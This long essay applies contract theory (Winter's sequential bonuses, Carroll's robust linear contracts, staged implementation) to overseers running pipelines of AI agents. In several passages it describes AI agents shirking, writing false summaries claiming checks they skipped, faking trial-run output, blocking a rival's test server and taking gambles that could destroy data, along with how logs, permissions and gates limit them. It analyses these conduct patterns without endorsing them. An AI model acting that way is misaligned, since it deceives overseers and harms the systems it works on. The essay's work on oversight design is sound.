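Bernstein and Winter exclude such terms from their main model. They report finding no sign of them in contracts with more than 2,500 stores in 35 American malls, and suggest that the terms may be too complex to write. This explanation seems weaker for a software platform, which can check who has joined and pay automatically. But the vendors must believe that the firm could afford the refunds if its project failed. The refund also has to match what a lone vendor loses. A vendor with idle capacity, which gives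 up only 1 by joining, would make 3 by joining alone. It could offer the other vendor a share of that to stay out.

Staying out may also become worse when others join. Suppose the workspace draws customers away from outsiders, so that a vendor that stays out loses 3 if the other joins. A vendor that expects the other to join would gain 2 by joining, before any fee, and lose 3 by staying out, so it will pay up to 5 to join. The firm can collect 10 from the two vendors even though the workspace is worth only 4 to them, leaving each 3 worse off than if the workspace had never existed. Even if the firm insists on a unique equilibrium, it can pay one vendor 4, charge the other 5 and make a profit of 1.

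In *Contracting with Externalities*, Segal (1999) shows that when an overseer commits to public offers, inefficiency arises from the scheme's effects on agents that refuse to join. An overseer whose dealings with each agent can depend on what the other agents tell it achieves an efficient outcome, but only by threatening anyone who deviates with the harshest punishment available. Full participation is therefore weak evidence that a scheme is good for the agents that joined.

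### Joining in public

So far the vendors have decided at the same time. Suppose instead that the firm keeps its offer open for two days, shows publicly who has joined and does not let anyone leave. The fee is 1.9, and a vendor loses nothing by spending a day alone in the workspace.

If A joins on the first day, B will join on the second, because it will gain 0.1 by doing so. A can foresee this, so it can guarantee itself 0.1 by joining on the first day. The same is true of B. Therefore, in every equilibrium where the vendors reason ahead like this, each gains at least 0.1, which is possible only if both join. The firm collects 3.8, or nearly 4 if it sets the fee closer to 2, without subsidising anyone.

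This works because joining first is visible and binding. Bernstein and Winter note that if some agents cannot see all the earlier decisions, the overseer has to return to divide and conquer. The firm therefore loses the whole saving if agents join secretly. For AI agents, the hidden abilities described above have the same effect, because vendor B may see that A's agent has joined without knowing whether it will contribute anything. The firm could require agents to pass a public test before it counts them as members.

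Letting vendors reverse a decision to join causes a similar problem. If A can withdraw its capacity on the second day, B has to guess whether A will stay while A guesses whether B will join, and both may end up outside. But vendors have good reasons to want a right to leave, because the firm may fix the fee in advance and decide later how much work to send. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment* (Han and Xiong, 2026) analyses contracts of this kind, in which a worker can quit after seeing how demanding the job is. A right to leave makes the offer safer for each vendor, but it also makes the first vendor's decision to join a weaker signal to the second. A notice period might be a reasonable compromise, since it would keep the first vendor in place long enough for the second to respond.

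Doubts about the other vendor also reduce what the firm can charge. At a fee of f, A gains 2 − f if B follows and loses 4 + f if it doesn't, so A should go first only if the probability that B will follow is at least (4 + f)/6. This threshold is 98% at a fee of 1.9, 83% at a fee of 1 and 67% with no fee. If A thinks there is a 10% chance that B has a better use for its capacity, A will go first only if the fee is at most 1.4.

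### Waiting for someone else to go first

Being alone in the workspace may be expensive even for a short time. Suppose the costs and benefits build up over the year, the vendors can join only once a month, and the arrangement has no end date. With a fee of 1 a year, a vendor that goes first loses 5/12 during its month alone, while each vendor loses only 1/12 in profit for a month in which both stay out, so each would like the other to go first. In one equilibrium, each joins with a probability of only 21% a month, and 1.7 months pass on average before either does. The calculation is the same for any interval, so if the vendors could join daily, the average wait would be 1.7 days.

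Gale (1995) proves a general version in *Dynamic Coordination Games*. With a fixed number of agents, every equilibrium approaches the efficient outcome as the time between decisions shrinks to zero. But if that time stays fixed, the delay in some equilibria grows in proportion to the number of agents. Software that can react within seconds should have an advantage here, but it loses that advantage if its owner needs a committee meeting to approve each decision. The overseer can also remove the option of waiting by giving A an offer that expires today and approaching B tomorrow.

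Quick reactions can do harm when agents are unsure whether the project is good. Each agent then has a further reason to wait, because it can learn from what the others do. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) finds that when the time between decisions is very short, agents soon start to copy one another and investment collapses. Longer periods remove this danger. Adding agents eventually only increases the number who delay. An overseer should therefore find out why its agents are hesitating before it tries to speed them up.

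Public, binding decisions may also fail to help if agents gain most from joining at the same time as others, perhaps because they can share the setup work. Heidhues and Melissas show in *Equilibria in a Dynamic Global Game* that there can then be several equilibria again.

### Steering agents by what they learn

*Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) shows that an overseer can sometimes guarantee participation by controlling what agents learn over time, even if it cannot pay them, bind them to their decisions or decide who moves when. The policy is named after the put option because it protects agents against a fall in participation, much as a put option protects its owner against a fall in price.

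Their model has a very large number of agents, each of which is either in or out. Being in is worth more when more of the others are in, and its value also depends on a fact nobody knows for certain. In the workspace, this could be how many outside customers will come. There must be at least one possible case, such as a flood of customers, in which being in is best even for a lone agent. All agents see what share of them are in, but each can change its own choice only at random moments. The designer's policy has four steps:

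1. It calculates a target, which is the share of agents that would be in at each moment if every agent with a chance to switch chose to be in.
2. While the actual share stays close to this target, it reveals nothing.
3. If the share falls too far behind, it releases public evidence that will very probably make agents slightly more optimistic but has a small chance of making them much more pessimistic. It then restarts the target from the current share.
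4. If the share falls behind again, it releases more evidence of the same kind.

For example, suppose agents think a surge of customers is 50% likely, and joining is worthwhile if that probability is above 30% and everyone else joins too. The designer could run a market test that moves their belief to either 50.5% or 40%. The average belief after the test must still be 50%, so the good result must have a probability of about 95%. The bad result moves beliefs only halfway to 30%, so the designer can still try again.

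The policy works backwards from the most favourable beliefs. Suppose agents are not quite optimistic enough for joining to be best whatever the others do. If they stay out, the next piece of evidence will very probably make them optimistic enough, and agents who can switch after that will join. An agent choosing now cannot change its choice for a while, and others will probably be joining in that time, so it does better to join at once. Agents with slightly more doubtful beliefs can foresee this, so they also have a reason to join. The argument extends in small steps to every belief above 30%.

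If agents' beliefs start below 30%, the designer should immediately release the evidence most likely to raise those beliefs just above that level, because agents will gradually leave while it waits.

Koh and colleagues prove that this policy closes the gap between partial and unique implementation: every equilibrium produces participation as close as the designer likes to the highest that any equilibrium could produce. The designer also has no reason to break its promise later, since it can still get every agent to participate even after bad news. Above 30%, it never has to release any information as long as agents participate.

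Unlike the two-day offer, the policy works when agents can change their minds and when each is too small to influence the others. It needs delays in switching, however short, because agents that could switch at any moment could all leave together before the designer had time to react.

The main result assumes infinitely many agents, and the version for a finite number is much weaker. Koh and colleagues' bound on the remaining gap shrinks with the ninth root of the number of agents, so reducing the bound to a tenth requires a billion times as many agents. The true gap may close faster, but the theorem guarantees little for an overseer with three agents. The overseer must also control most of what agents learn and still have information to reveal. Agents must keep trusting each other's reasoning even after others have behaved in ways the theory rules out, which Koh and colleagues acknowledge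 is arguably a stronger assumption than static models need.

### Paying agents to stay out

An overseer doesn't always want every agent to take part. Suppose that before releasing its software, the firm asks the writing, testing and deploying agents to repair any defect in their own parts. Each part has a 50% chance of being defective, and only the agent responsible for it knows whether it is. Making a repair lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and each defect left in place halves the chance that the software works. The firm sees which agents sign up for repairs and whether the software works, but not whether the agents that signed up made any repairs.

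If the firm pays a bonus only to agents that sign up, every agent will sign up, including those with nothing to repair and those that intend to do nothing. The firm and the other agents then learn nothing from seeing an agent sign up. To be sure every defect is repaired, the firm has to pay Winter's ranked bonuses of 8, 4 and 2, which total 14.

*Pay to Quit* (Park and Sohn, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes the opposite. If the software works, an agent that opted out gets a slightly larger bonus than it would have got for signing up. An agent whose part is sound now opts out, because the software is just as likely to work either way. An agent that has a defect but doesn't intend to repair it also does better by opting out. Signing up is therefore a sign of effort, because only an agent that will carry out a repair has a reason to do it. The repair makes its bonus more likely, by enough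 to cover both the cost of the repair and the slightly lower rate.

The firm can use this sign to pay less, because an agent that can count on its colleagues needs a smaller bonus. It promises the first-ranked agent 8 if both others opt out, 4 if one signs up and 2 if both do, which averages 4.5. The second-ranked agent gets 4 if the third opts out and 2 if it signs up, which averages 3. The third gets 2. The expected total is 9.5, compared with 14 for bonuses that reward only signing up and 6 for partial implementation.

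The guarantee costs more when the parts are more reliable. The expected total is 13.0 if each part is 90% likely to be sound, and 6.6 if each is 10% likely. When most parts are sound, most agents opt out, and an agent that opts out gives the others no assurance, because under the contract its part could still have a defect that it chose to ignore.

Park and Sohn assume that each agent knows the state of its own part. An AI agent that wrongly believes its code is sound will opt out, leave the defect in place, and collect the higher bonus if the software happens to work. The scheme also relies on agents responding to a very small difference between two bonuses. A larger difference would be easier to notice, but it would cost more and weaken the incentive to repair anything.

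The basic model assumes that careless repairs are harmless, but an agent that carelessly edits working code can break it. Park and Sohn show that when this is possible, the firm can also separate the agents by paying slightly more for signing up. An agent with a defective part then signs up, while an agent with a sound part opts out to avoid either the effort of careful work or the risk of damage. Under this contract, an agent reassures the others by opting out, so the guarantee is cheaper when parts are more reliable.

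## The order in which agents act

After its agents have joined, an overseer can still choose the order in which they work and what each agent sees of the others' work. In Winter's example, three agents each choose whether to work at a cost of 1, and each agent that shirks halves the chance of success. If they choose simultaneously, the bonuses must total 6 for everyone working to be an equilibrium, and 14 for it to be the only equilibrium. If they work one after another and each sees whether its predecessors worked, bonuses totaling 4.48 are enough to make everyone working the only equilibrium, provided the agents think ahead.

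### Three agents in a row

Winter's *Optimal incentives for sequential production processes* (2006) derives the cheapest bonuses for work done in sequence. If A goes first, B second and C last, the bonuses are 1.14, 1.33 and 2, plus very small sums to break ties. Economists check a scheme like this by backward induction, which starts with the last agent's choice and works back to the first.

| Agent and bonus | What it sees | Chance of success if it shirks → works | Value of the rise to the agent | Choice |
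|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, 2 | A and B worked | 0.5 → 1 | 1 | Work |
| C, 2 | One of them shirked | 0.25 → 0.5 | 0.5 | Shirk |
| C, 2 | Both shirked | 0.125 → 0.25 | 0.25 | Shirk |
| B, 1.33 | A worked | 0.25 → 1 | 1 | Work |
| B, 1.33 | A shirked | 0.125 → 0.25 | 0.17 | Shirk |
| A, 1.14 | – | 0.125 → 1 | 1 | Work |

C works only if both A and B did. If A works, B knows that shirking would make C shirk too, which would lower the chance of success to 0.25. If A shirks, C will shirk whatever B does, so B has little reason to work. A's choice therefore determines whether everyone works or nobody does.

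A gets the smallest bonus because its shirking does the most damage. This reverses the ranking in the simultaneous scheme. C influences nobody and gets a bonus of 2, the same as it would need if everyone acted at once. With ten agents in a row, the bonuses total 11.6, slightly more than the 10 that their work costs them and far below the 2,046 needed when they all act at once.

The guarantee depends on A trusting the table. Suppose B and C both planned to shirk whatever they saw. A would then shirk too, and universal shirking would be an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. But C's plan isn't credible, because C would do better by working if it saw A and B work. An equilibrium is "subgame-perfect" if every agent's plan is its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Here, the only such equilibrium is the one in which everyone works. A has to know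 B's and C's bonuses to identify it, so an overseer can't combine this scheme with the lottery that hides them.

### Who should go first

When agents have different costs of working, the one with the highest cost should go first. Winter (2024) states this as a general result in a set of lecture slides, *Optimal Incentives for Sequential Production*. If the costs are 2, 1.5 and 1, the bonuses total 6.29 when the highest-cost agent goes first and 7.14 when it goes last.

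The slides also show that the most important tasks, where shirking most reduces the chance of success, should come last. The last agent has no successors who could react to its shirking, so its task must itself give it a reason to work. Suppose shirking on one of three tasks cuts the chance of success to 80%, 50% or 20% of what it would have been, depending on the task. The bonuses total 3.45 with the 20% task last and 7.75 with the 80% task last. An overseer can rarely reorder the tasks in a software project, since code must be written before it can be tested, but it can often choose which model does each task.

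### What each agent should see

A firm may not want to run everything in sequence, because parallel work is faster. *Co-location and Incentives* (Winter, 2006) gives a formula for each agent's bonus in any arrangement where some agents see others' efforts before choosing their own. The overseer takes the chance of success if everyone works and subtracts the chance if this agent shirks and everyone who would learn of it, directly or through others, shirks too. The bonus is the agent's cost of effort divided by that difference.

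The first column below shows the totals the formula gives for the three agents. The second shows the cost of also ruling out other equilibria, calculated by the same step-by-step elimination as before.

| Who sees what | Work by everyone is an equilibrium | It is the only credible one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anything | 6 | 14 |
| B and C see A but not each other | 5.14 | 7.14 |
| C sees A and B, who work in parallel | 4.67 | 8.67 |
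| B sees A, and C sees both | 4.48 | 4.48 |

The guarantee costs nothing extra only when each agent sees everything that came before. If two agents choose at the same time, the earlier coordination problem returns between them. In Winter's formula, it makes no difference whether C sees what A did, because C can already infer it from B's behaviour. But the formula requires only an equilibrium. If C sees only B, it could see B work and suspect that A had shirked, so an overseer who wants the guarantee should show C the whole record.

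Gaps in the record raise the required bonuses only slightly. If each later agent has a 50% chance of seeing what any given predecessor did, and assumes the predecessor worked when it sees nothing, the bonuses that make it an equilibrium for every agent to work total 4.96, compared with 4.54 when the chance is 90%. The difference is small because an agent can't tell who will notice if it shirks, so shirking is still risky.

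### When seeing more does harm

All these savings require agents' efforts to be complements. *Transparency and incentives among peers* (Winter, 2010) finds that transparency lowers the cost of incentives when efforts are complements and that substitution hinders this. If efforts are substitutes, an agent that sees a colleague shirk has more reason to work, so being seen does not deter the colleague from shirking. An overseer who wants every agent to work must then pay the same bonuses whatever the agents can see.

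An overseer who pays less than that can get worse results by letting agents watch each other. Suppose a strong and a weak agent review the same code. The strong one finds a serious defect 80% of the time alone, the weak one 50%, and the two together 95%. Reviewing costs each of them 1, and each gets 3 if the defect is found. If they choose at the same time, the strong agent works whatever it expects the weak one to do, so the weak one shirks and they find the defect 80% of the time. If the strong agent instead goes first while the weak one watches, the weak one works only if the strong one shirks. The strong agent then gets 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 on average from working and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from shirking. It therefore shirks, and the detection rate falls to 50%.

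Winter recommends putting people who handle different stages of one product in the same room, rather than people who do the same job on different products. For AI agents, this suggests showing the tester the log of the agent that wrote the code and keeping parallel reviewers apart. Winter cites a study in which software teams sharing a "war room" were twice as productive as those in closed offices. The study is weak support for his explanation, because sharing a room also makes it easier to talk.

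### Claims and challenges

An overseer can also use stages to learn something that the agents know and it does not. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed how much this can achieve. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, explain the method with an example from Hart and Moore. A buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but no court can tell. They want the buyer to pay the true value, so they agree on these rules:

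1. The buyer states the value. If it says 14, it pays 14 and they stop.
2. If the buyer says 10, the seller can accept 10 or challenge the claim.
3. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If it buys, the seller receives the fine as well as the 6. If it refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer says 10. If the seller challenges, the buyer will buy, because a gain of 14 − 6 = 8 is better than a 50% chance of something worth 14. The seller therefore challenges, since that earns it 15 instead of the 10 it would get by accepting. The buyer ends up 1 worse off than with no deal, but would have broken even by being honest. If the good really is worth 10, a challenged buyer refuses, because a gain of 10 − 6 = 4 is worse than a 50% chance of something worth 10. The seller would lose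 4 by challenging, so it accepts the honest claim.

No mechanism in which the parties move only once, at the same time, can do this reliably. Maskin had shown that such mechanisms can make an outcome the unique equilibrium only if the overseer's rule is "monotonic". A monotonic rule that picks an outcome in one situation must also pick it in any other situation where it is no less attractive to anyone. The pricing rule here is not monotonic, because a sale at 10 is more attractive to the buyer when the good is worth 14 and no less attractive to the seller, yet the rule then requires a price of 14. Moore and Repullo proved that if the agents move in stages and there is money or some other divisible good, an overseer can implement any rule with three or more agents and nearly any rule with two. For example, an overseer could pay for a job according to its difficulty if two of the agents know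 how difficult it is.

### Small doubts

In the example, each side knows the value for certain and knows that the other does too. Aghion and colleagues instead give each side a very small chance of being wrong and make the buyer's information more accurate than the seller's. Suppose the buyer always told the truth. If the buyer said 10, a seller with evidence that the good is worth 14 would trust the better-informed buyer, decide that its own evidence must be mistaken, and not challenge. But then a buyer who knows the good is worth 14 could say 10 and save 4. So the buyer can't always be honest in equilibrium, however small the chance of error.

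Changing the fines doesn't fix this. Aghion and colleagues prove that any staged mechanism that has finitely many states and strategies and implements a non-monotonic rule has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubt of this kind. So without certainty, staged mechanisms lose much of their advantage over simple ones.

Moving first has a similar weakness, which Kyle Bagwell described in 1995. Suppose there are only two agents, A acts before B, and shirking by either still halves the chance of success. Without errors in the log, bonuses of 1.33 for A and 2 for B are enough, compared with 2 each if the agents move together. If the overseer pays slightly more, 1.4 and 2.1, but the log records A's effort wrongly 1% of the time, a problem appears. When B is certain that A works, it treats any report of shirking as an error and works anyway. A's shirking then halves the chance of success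 instead of quartering it, which reduces A's expected bonus by only 0.7, so A shirks. For an equilibrium in which both agents are certain to work, the overseer has to go back to paying 2 each. The bad equilibrium, in which both shirk, also returns, because B will dismiss a report that A worked if it is certain that A shirks.

However, the argument requires B to be certain. In another equilibrium, A shirks about once in a thousand runs, B ignores about one bad report in eight, and the project still succeeds 99.5% of the time. Agents with a track record are even easier to deal with. If B has seen that A is careless at least one time in a thousand for reasons unrelated to its bonus, and careful at least 9% of the time whatever its bonus, then B believes both good and bad reports, and A's best choice is to work. Since every current AI agent is sometimes careless, Bagwell's result seems only to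 limit how small the bonuses in a pipeline can be, as long as agents fail more often than the log does.

### Asking less of the agents

*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, a 2016 Bank of England working paper, objects that Aghion and colleagues allow too many kinds of doubt. It argues that each player typically knows its own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only doubts consistent with this. This restriction is reasonable when the hidden fact is what a buyer wants. It helps less when the hidden fact is whether a piece of code works, because the agent that tested the code may know this better than the agent that wrote it.

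Another reply is to settle for getting the right outcome nearly always. Glazer and Perry (1994), in *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*, show that a finite game in which agents take turns can implement almost any rule in this sense. Agents can solve the game by repeatedly discarding strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Aghion and colleagues point out that the overseer must commit to carrying out, with small probability, outcomes that everyone knows to be very inefficient. The parties would want to renegotiate those outcomes.

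Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) relax backward induction. As Koh and colleagues describe it, this approach assumes that agents initially expect one another to be rational, but lets them believe anything after a surprise. The 4.48 scheme can fail under this assumption. If B expected A to shirk and then sees A work, B may conclude that its colleagues don't reason as the theory says, and doubt C as well.

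The overseer can protect against such doubts by paying larger bonuses. Suppose A and B each think there is a 10% chance that every later agent will shirk whatever it sees. Bonuses of 1.25, 1.43 and 2 still make the agents work, for a total of 4.68. If A and B think the chance is 50%, each agent needs a bonus of 2, for a total of 6. When the agents act at the same time, bonuses totalling 6 make them work only if each is certain that both colleagues will work. An overseer that already pays 6 can therefore make its agents work despite much more doubt just by putting them in sequence.

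Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested the buyer-seller mechanism in a laboratory. Many buyers lied even when both sides knew the value, largely because they doubted that the seller would respond rationally. A little uncertainty about the value made lying more common.

### Hiring agents in sequence

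Recent work on "sequential contracts" mostly concerns the order of hiring or searching rather than how agents react to each other's effort. In *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids* (2026), a single agent decides which investments to survey and in what order. In *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (2025), an overseer assigns jobs one at a time until a deadline and sees how long each job took but not how hard the agent tried. In *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026), the overseer knows all the agents in advance and chooses which to approach next.

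*Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the question of timing. In its model, agents become available one at a time, and the overseer must offer each a share of the reward before knowing who will come later. The main results are for substitutes, meaning agents whose work overlaps. If agents choose their effort after all the offers are out, the overseer can always earn at least a fixed fraction of what it would have earned had it known in advance who would come. If each agent must decide on the spot, the overseer has no such guarantee, and the worst-case shortfall grows without limit as the number of agents rises. An agent that commits early needs to know that its work will still matter, so the overseer can't later hire a better agent that would make it redundant. Where possible, an overseer whose agents do overlapping work should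 therefore finish hiring before any of them starts.

### Pipelines of AI agents

In a pipeline of AI agents, the overseer sets the schedule and decides what goes into each agent's context. This gives it an advantage over an employer, because it can add the log of earlier steps to the next agent's context. If reading the log took effort, an agent that expected its predecessors to work would skip it, and the predecessors would then have no reason to work.

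If the overseer could read effort from the log, it wouldn't need Winter's scheme, because it could pay each agent 1 for working, or 3 in all. The scheme is useful when the next agent can judge the work better than the overseer can. In the software firm, the tester has to run the code and will notice if the writer has been careless, while the firm sees only a trial run at the end.

The record has to be accurate, and an agent's summary of its own work may not be, because a careless agent can write that it checked everything when it didn't. The overseer should therefore have the surrounding software record commands and their results, and should prevent agents from editing the record. As the calculations above show, missing entries are much less of a problem than false ones.

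Reruns are a more serious difficulty, because firms routinely restart a pipeline that fails. Suppose the firm will run the project once more after a failure, with the same bonuses, and everyone will work the second time. If A shirks on the first run and the others follow, A gets its bonus either by luck on that run or by working on the second. It still always gets the bonus, and one time in eight it avoids working altogether, so no bonus, however large, makes it work the first time. The firm can fix this by paying more for success on the first run. If the rerun bonuses still total 4.48, the first-run bonuses must be 1.29, 1.67 and 3, or 5.95 in all.

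The agents must also be unable to change the order. If B can start before A finishes, they in effect choose at the same time, and the guarantee becomes more expensive. If C is allowed to redo A's work, A has less to lose by shirking. The overseer can prevent both with the scheduler and file permissions, although a ban on repairs would sometimes leave a defect that C could easily have fixed.

An AI agent may also be too helpful. The scheme depends on B and C stopping work when they see that A has shirked. If they keep working even when this leaves them worse off, as Fable 5 usually did beside a scripted partner, A loses only 0.5 × 1.14 = 0.57 in expected bonus by shirking. A therefore shirks, and the chance of success falls to one half. An overseer that knew C would always work could pay C nothing, A 1.33 and B 2, for a total of 3.33. The overseer should therefore test what each model does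 after seeing careless work before setting the bonuses.

Another option is to put a gate between the steps, so that agent B acts only if agent A's work passes a check. Bergemann and colleagues analyse a related order of moves, in which a weak monitor sets a stronger agent's permissions before that agent acts. A gate stops the project when the check fails, even if the later agents would have continued, but it can be no more reliable than the check.

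## Contracts for agents whose possible actions are unknown

The bonuses and schedules described so far work only if the overseer can list every action open to its agents. In the software example, a bonus of 11 failed when the writing agent could fake the trial run, and the firm could not have allowed for this if it had never thought of faking. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies an overseer that knows some of the actions its agent can take, suspects there are others, and cannot say how likely they are. Carroll finds that the overseer gets the best worst-case guarantee by paying the agent a fixed share of its output.

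### The guarantee from a fixed share

Suppose the overseer knows one action, which produces output worth y on average and costs the agent c. The agent receives a share s of the output and the overseer keeps the rest. Neither output nor the agent's pay can fall below zero. (Economists call the limit on pay "limited liability".) The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The agent can get sy − c from the known action, so it will choose another action only if that leaves it at least as well off.
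2. No action has a negative cost, so the agent's average pay must be at least sy − c, whatever it does.
3. For each unit the agent is paid, the overseer keeps (1 − s)/s. The overseer therefore gets at least (1 − s)/s × (sy − c), which equals (1 − s)(y − c/s).

Giving the agent a larger share makes it harder to tempt but leaves less for the overseer. The best compromise is s = √(c/y), which guarantees the overseer (√y − √c)².

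If y is 100 and c is 25, the best share is one half, which guarantees the overseer 25. The worst unforeseen action costs the agent nothing and produces 50. It pays the agent 25, the same as the agent would gain from the known action after subtracting its cost. If the overseer knew that the agent's only alternative was to do nothing, it could offer a quarter of the output, which just covers the agent's cost, and keep 75.

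| Agent's share | Overseer gets if the agent takes the known action | Overseer's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 0 |
| 35% | 65 | 18.6 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 16.7 |

An overseer that knows several actions should calculate √y − √c for each and base the share on the action with the largest difference. A second action that produced 64 at a cost of 4 would create less value than the first (60 rather than 75) but would raise the guarantee to 36. Low-cost actions are easier to protect because the agent saves less by taking a shortcut.

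### Why a share is safer than a bonus

Suppose the known action produces either 50 or 150, with equal chances, and the overseer pays a bonus of 100 only when output is 150. After its costs the agent gets 25, the same as with a half share. But the agent may also have an unforeseen gamble that costs nothing and produces 150 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. This gamble also pays the agent 25, but leaves the overseer with only 12.5. The best bonus for an output of 150 is about 87, which guarantees the overseer 13.4. With a half share, any gamble that pays the agent 25 must produce 50 on average, so the overseer also gets 25.

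Carroll's proof generalises this by plotting the agent's pay as a curve against output. By gambling, an agent might reach any average of points on the curve. Among the averages that pay the agent enough, Carroll takes the one that is worst for the overseer and replaces the curve with a straight line that touches it there. The line is never below the old curve, so the agent gets at least as much from the known action as before. The line also ties what the overseer receives to the agent's pay at every level of output, so the overseer's guarantee is at least as good.

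The overseer cannot improve the guarantee by asking the agent what it can do. Carroll proves that a menu of contracts, from which agents with different abilities would choose, guarantees no more than the best single contract.

*Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that a lottery does help. In the example, the overseer could draw a share of 40% with probability 4/7 and 60% otherwise, and tell the agent the result before it acts. This raises the average guarantee from 25 to 30, because no single set of hidden actions is the worst for both shares. The most damaging shortcut at 40% produces 37.5, but an agent with a 60% share would reject it. The gain depends on the agent's abilities not changing with the draw, which is reasonable to assume for a model that has finished training.

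### Sharing output among a team

Dai and Toikka (2022), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, extend the result to several agents. They find that the agents' pay should rise and fall together, and that the best guarantee comes from giving each agent a fixed share of the team's total output. If two agents could prefer different outcomes under a contract, it guarantees the overseer no more profit than paying nothing.

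In a 2017 draft, Dai and Toikka illustrate the problem using a tournament in which two agents compete for a bonus that goes to whichever produces more. Suppose two coding agents compete this way, and each discovers that it can win by blocking the other's access to a shared test server. If only one blocks, it gets the whole bonus and the other gets nothing. If both block, neither produces anything and they split the bonus. Each agent does better by blocking whatever the other does, so both block and the overseer pays the bonus for no output.

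Winter's ranked bonuses are unequal but avoid this problem because every agent gets its bonus when the same event occurs. A scheme that pays a tester for each defect and fines the writer still has the problem.

Sharing output still leaves each agent tempted to rely on the others. Dai and Toikka's formulas imply that the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the agents' costs, and that the guarantee is (√y − the sum of those roots)², where y is the output. If the job still produces 100 and costs 25 in total, the guarantee is 25 with one agent, 8.6 if two agents split the work equally, 1.8 with three and nothing with four. With two agents, each gets about 35% of the output, so it bears only 35% of any loss. Each will therefore accept a shortcut that saves its entire cost of 12.5, even if output falls by as much as 35. Two such shortcuts can reduce output from 100 to 29, and the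 overseer keeps 29% of that.

An overseer worried about unforeseen actions therefore has a reason to give the whole job to one agent if one can do it. A team contract also does not protect against the coordination failures that Winter's bonuses prevent, because Dai and Toikka assume that the agents reach the equilibrium that is best for the overseer. They note that much the same results hold if the agents reach the equilibrium that is worst for the overseer, as long as no other equilibrium is better for all the agents.

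Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, finds that the best robust contracts must make one agent's pay depend on another's results, even when the agents' tasks are separate. In symmetric cases with two possible results per agent, each agent's pay rises when the other does well.

One agent may also work for several overseers, as when two firms rent the same vendor's agent. Marku, Ocampo and Tondji (2022) find in *Robust Contracts in Common Agency* that each overseer can again do no better than a contract that ties its own receipts to the agent's total revenue. But when one overseer takes a larger share, it also weakens the agent's incentive to work for the others. The agent therefore gets a smaller share than it would under a joint contract from the overseers, and the total value to all parties is lower.

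### Actions that do serious damage

All these guarantees assume that the worst an agent can do is produce nothing. The UK AI Security Institute points out that Carroll's result excludes actions such as corporate sabotage, which an overseer of AI agents cannot ignore.

Suppose the agent with a half share discovers a costless gamble that produces 101 or −1,000 with equal chances. For example, it might install an untested change that either slightly improves a system or destroys its data. The agent's pay cannot fall below zero, so the gamble pays it 0.5 × 50.5 = 25.25 on average, more than the 25 it gets from honest work. The overseer loses an average of 474.75.

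Carroll's formula allows for losses if the overseer measures output from its lowest possible level, which here is −1,000. The overseer then pays the agent a share of the amount by which output exceeds −1,000. The best such contract guarantees the overseer only −207, so an overseer with no other protection would do better not to use the agent. The guarantee is positive only if the largest possible loss is below 56.25, a little over half of what honest work produces.

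The overseer can reduce the largest possible loss by restricting what the agent can do. If backups and spending limits keep that loss to 20, the guarantee is 15.5. If the largest possible loss is 50, the guarantee is 2.5. An overseer can set such limits without knowing which actions would cause the damage, but banning particular actions requires more knowledge. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, the designer can prohibit any action only because it has a complete list of possible actions and is unsure only which of them the agent can carry out. Tighter limits also prevent useful work, and the UK AI Security Institute lists the best trade-off between usefulness and the probability of harm as an open problem.

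Caps on pay are less effective. With a cap of 50, the agent gains nothing from output above 100, so the gamble pays it only 25 and no longer tempts it. But a gamble that produces 100 with 51% probability, and −1,000 otherwise, pays 25.5 and still tempts it. The temptation comes from the floor on the agent's pay, which a cap does not change. A cap is more useful against faked results, which Carroll's model leaves out because it assumes the overseer sees the true output. If an agent with a half share faked an output of 10,000, it would collect 5,000 without a cap and 50 with one.

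Making the agent bear losses removes the cause of the problem. If a vendor deposits 500 and bears half of any loss, the gamble costs it 224.75 on average, which restores the original guarantee of 25. If the vendor could cover any loss, the overseer could sell it the entire output for a fixed 75. Carroll notes that this "selling the firm" solution gives the overseer the full value of the known action, so robustness would not reduce the overseer's payoff. However, few vendors could cover the damage that an agent might do to a hospital or a power grid.

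A developer that trains its own agent can use negative rewards instead of a deposit. Since it gives up nothing by assigning rewards, it could in principle make the agent's reward equal to the overseer's entire gain or loss. But training can penalise only damage that happens during training and that the developer notices, so it will not have penalised an action the agent first discovers after deployment.

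An agent may also want to take a harmful action for its own sake. Carroll's model can allow for this if the benefit to the agent is limited. If an unforeseen action could be worth up to 24 to the agent apart from its pay, the best share in the original example rises from 50% to 70% and the guarantee falls from 25 to 9. If the action could be worth up to 75, the guarantee falls to zero. Carroll says that the model is unsuitable when such benefits could be very large, as when an agent can steal all the output. The model would therefore also be unsuitable for an AI agent with a strong aim of its own that conflicts with the overseer's.

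### Unknown beliefs

An overseer can know every action its agents could take and still be wrong about what they believe. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris began a separate line of research on this problem with *Robust Mechanism Design* in 2005. They wanted mechanisms that do not depend on assumptions about what agents believe about each other, about each other's beliefs, and so on.

*Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) gives an example of how fragile such assumptions can be. Two bidders each have a value between 0 and 1 for an object. Half the time the two values are independent, and half the time they are the same, but neither bidder knows which case applies. The seller charges the higher bidder its full bid and also makes each bidder take a side bet that pays 1 if the two bids are identical and costs 1 if they differ. An honest bidder breaks even on the bet on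 average. A bidder that understates its value is certain to lose the bet, because its bid can no longer match the other's. Both therefore bid honestly, and the seller collects the higher bidder's full value, about 0.58 on average.

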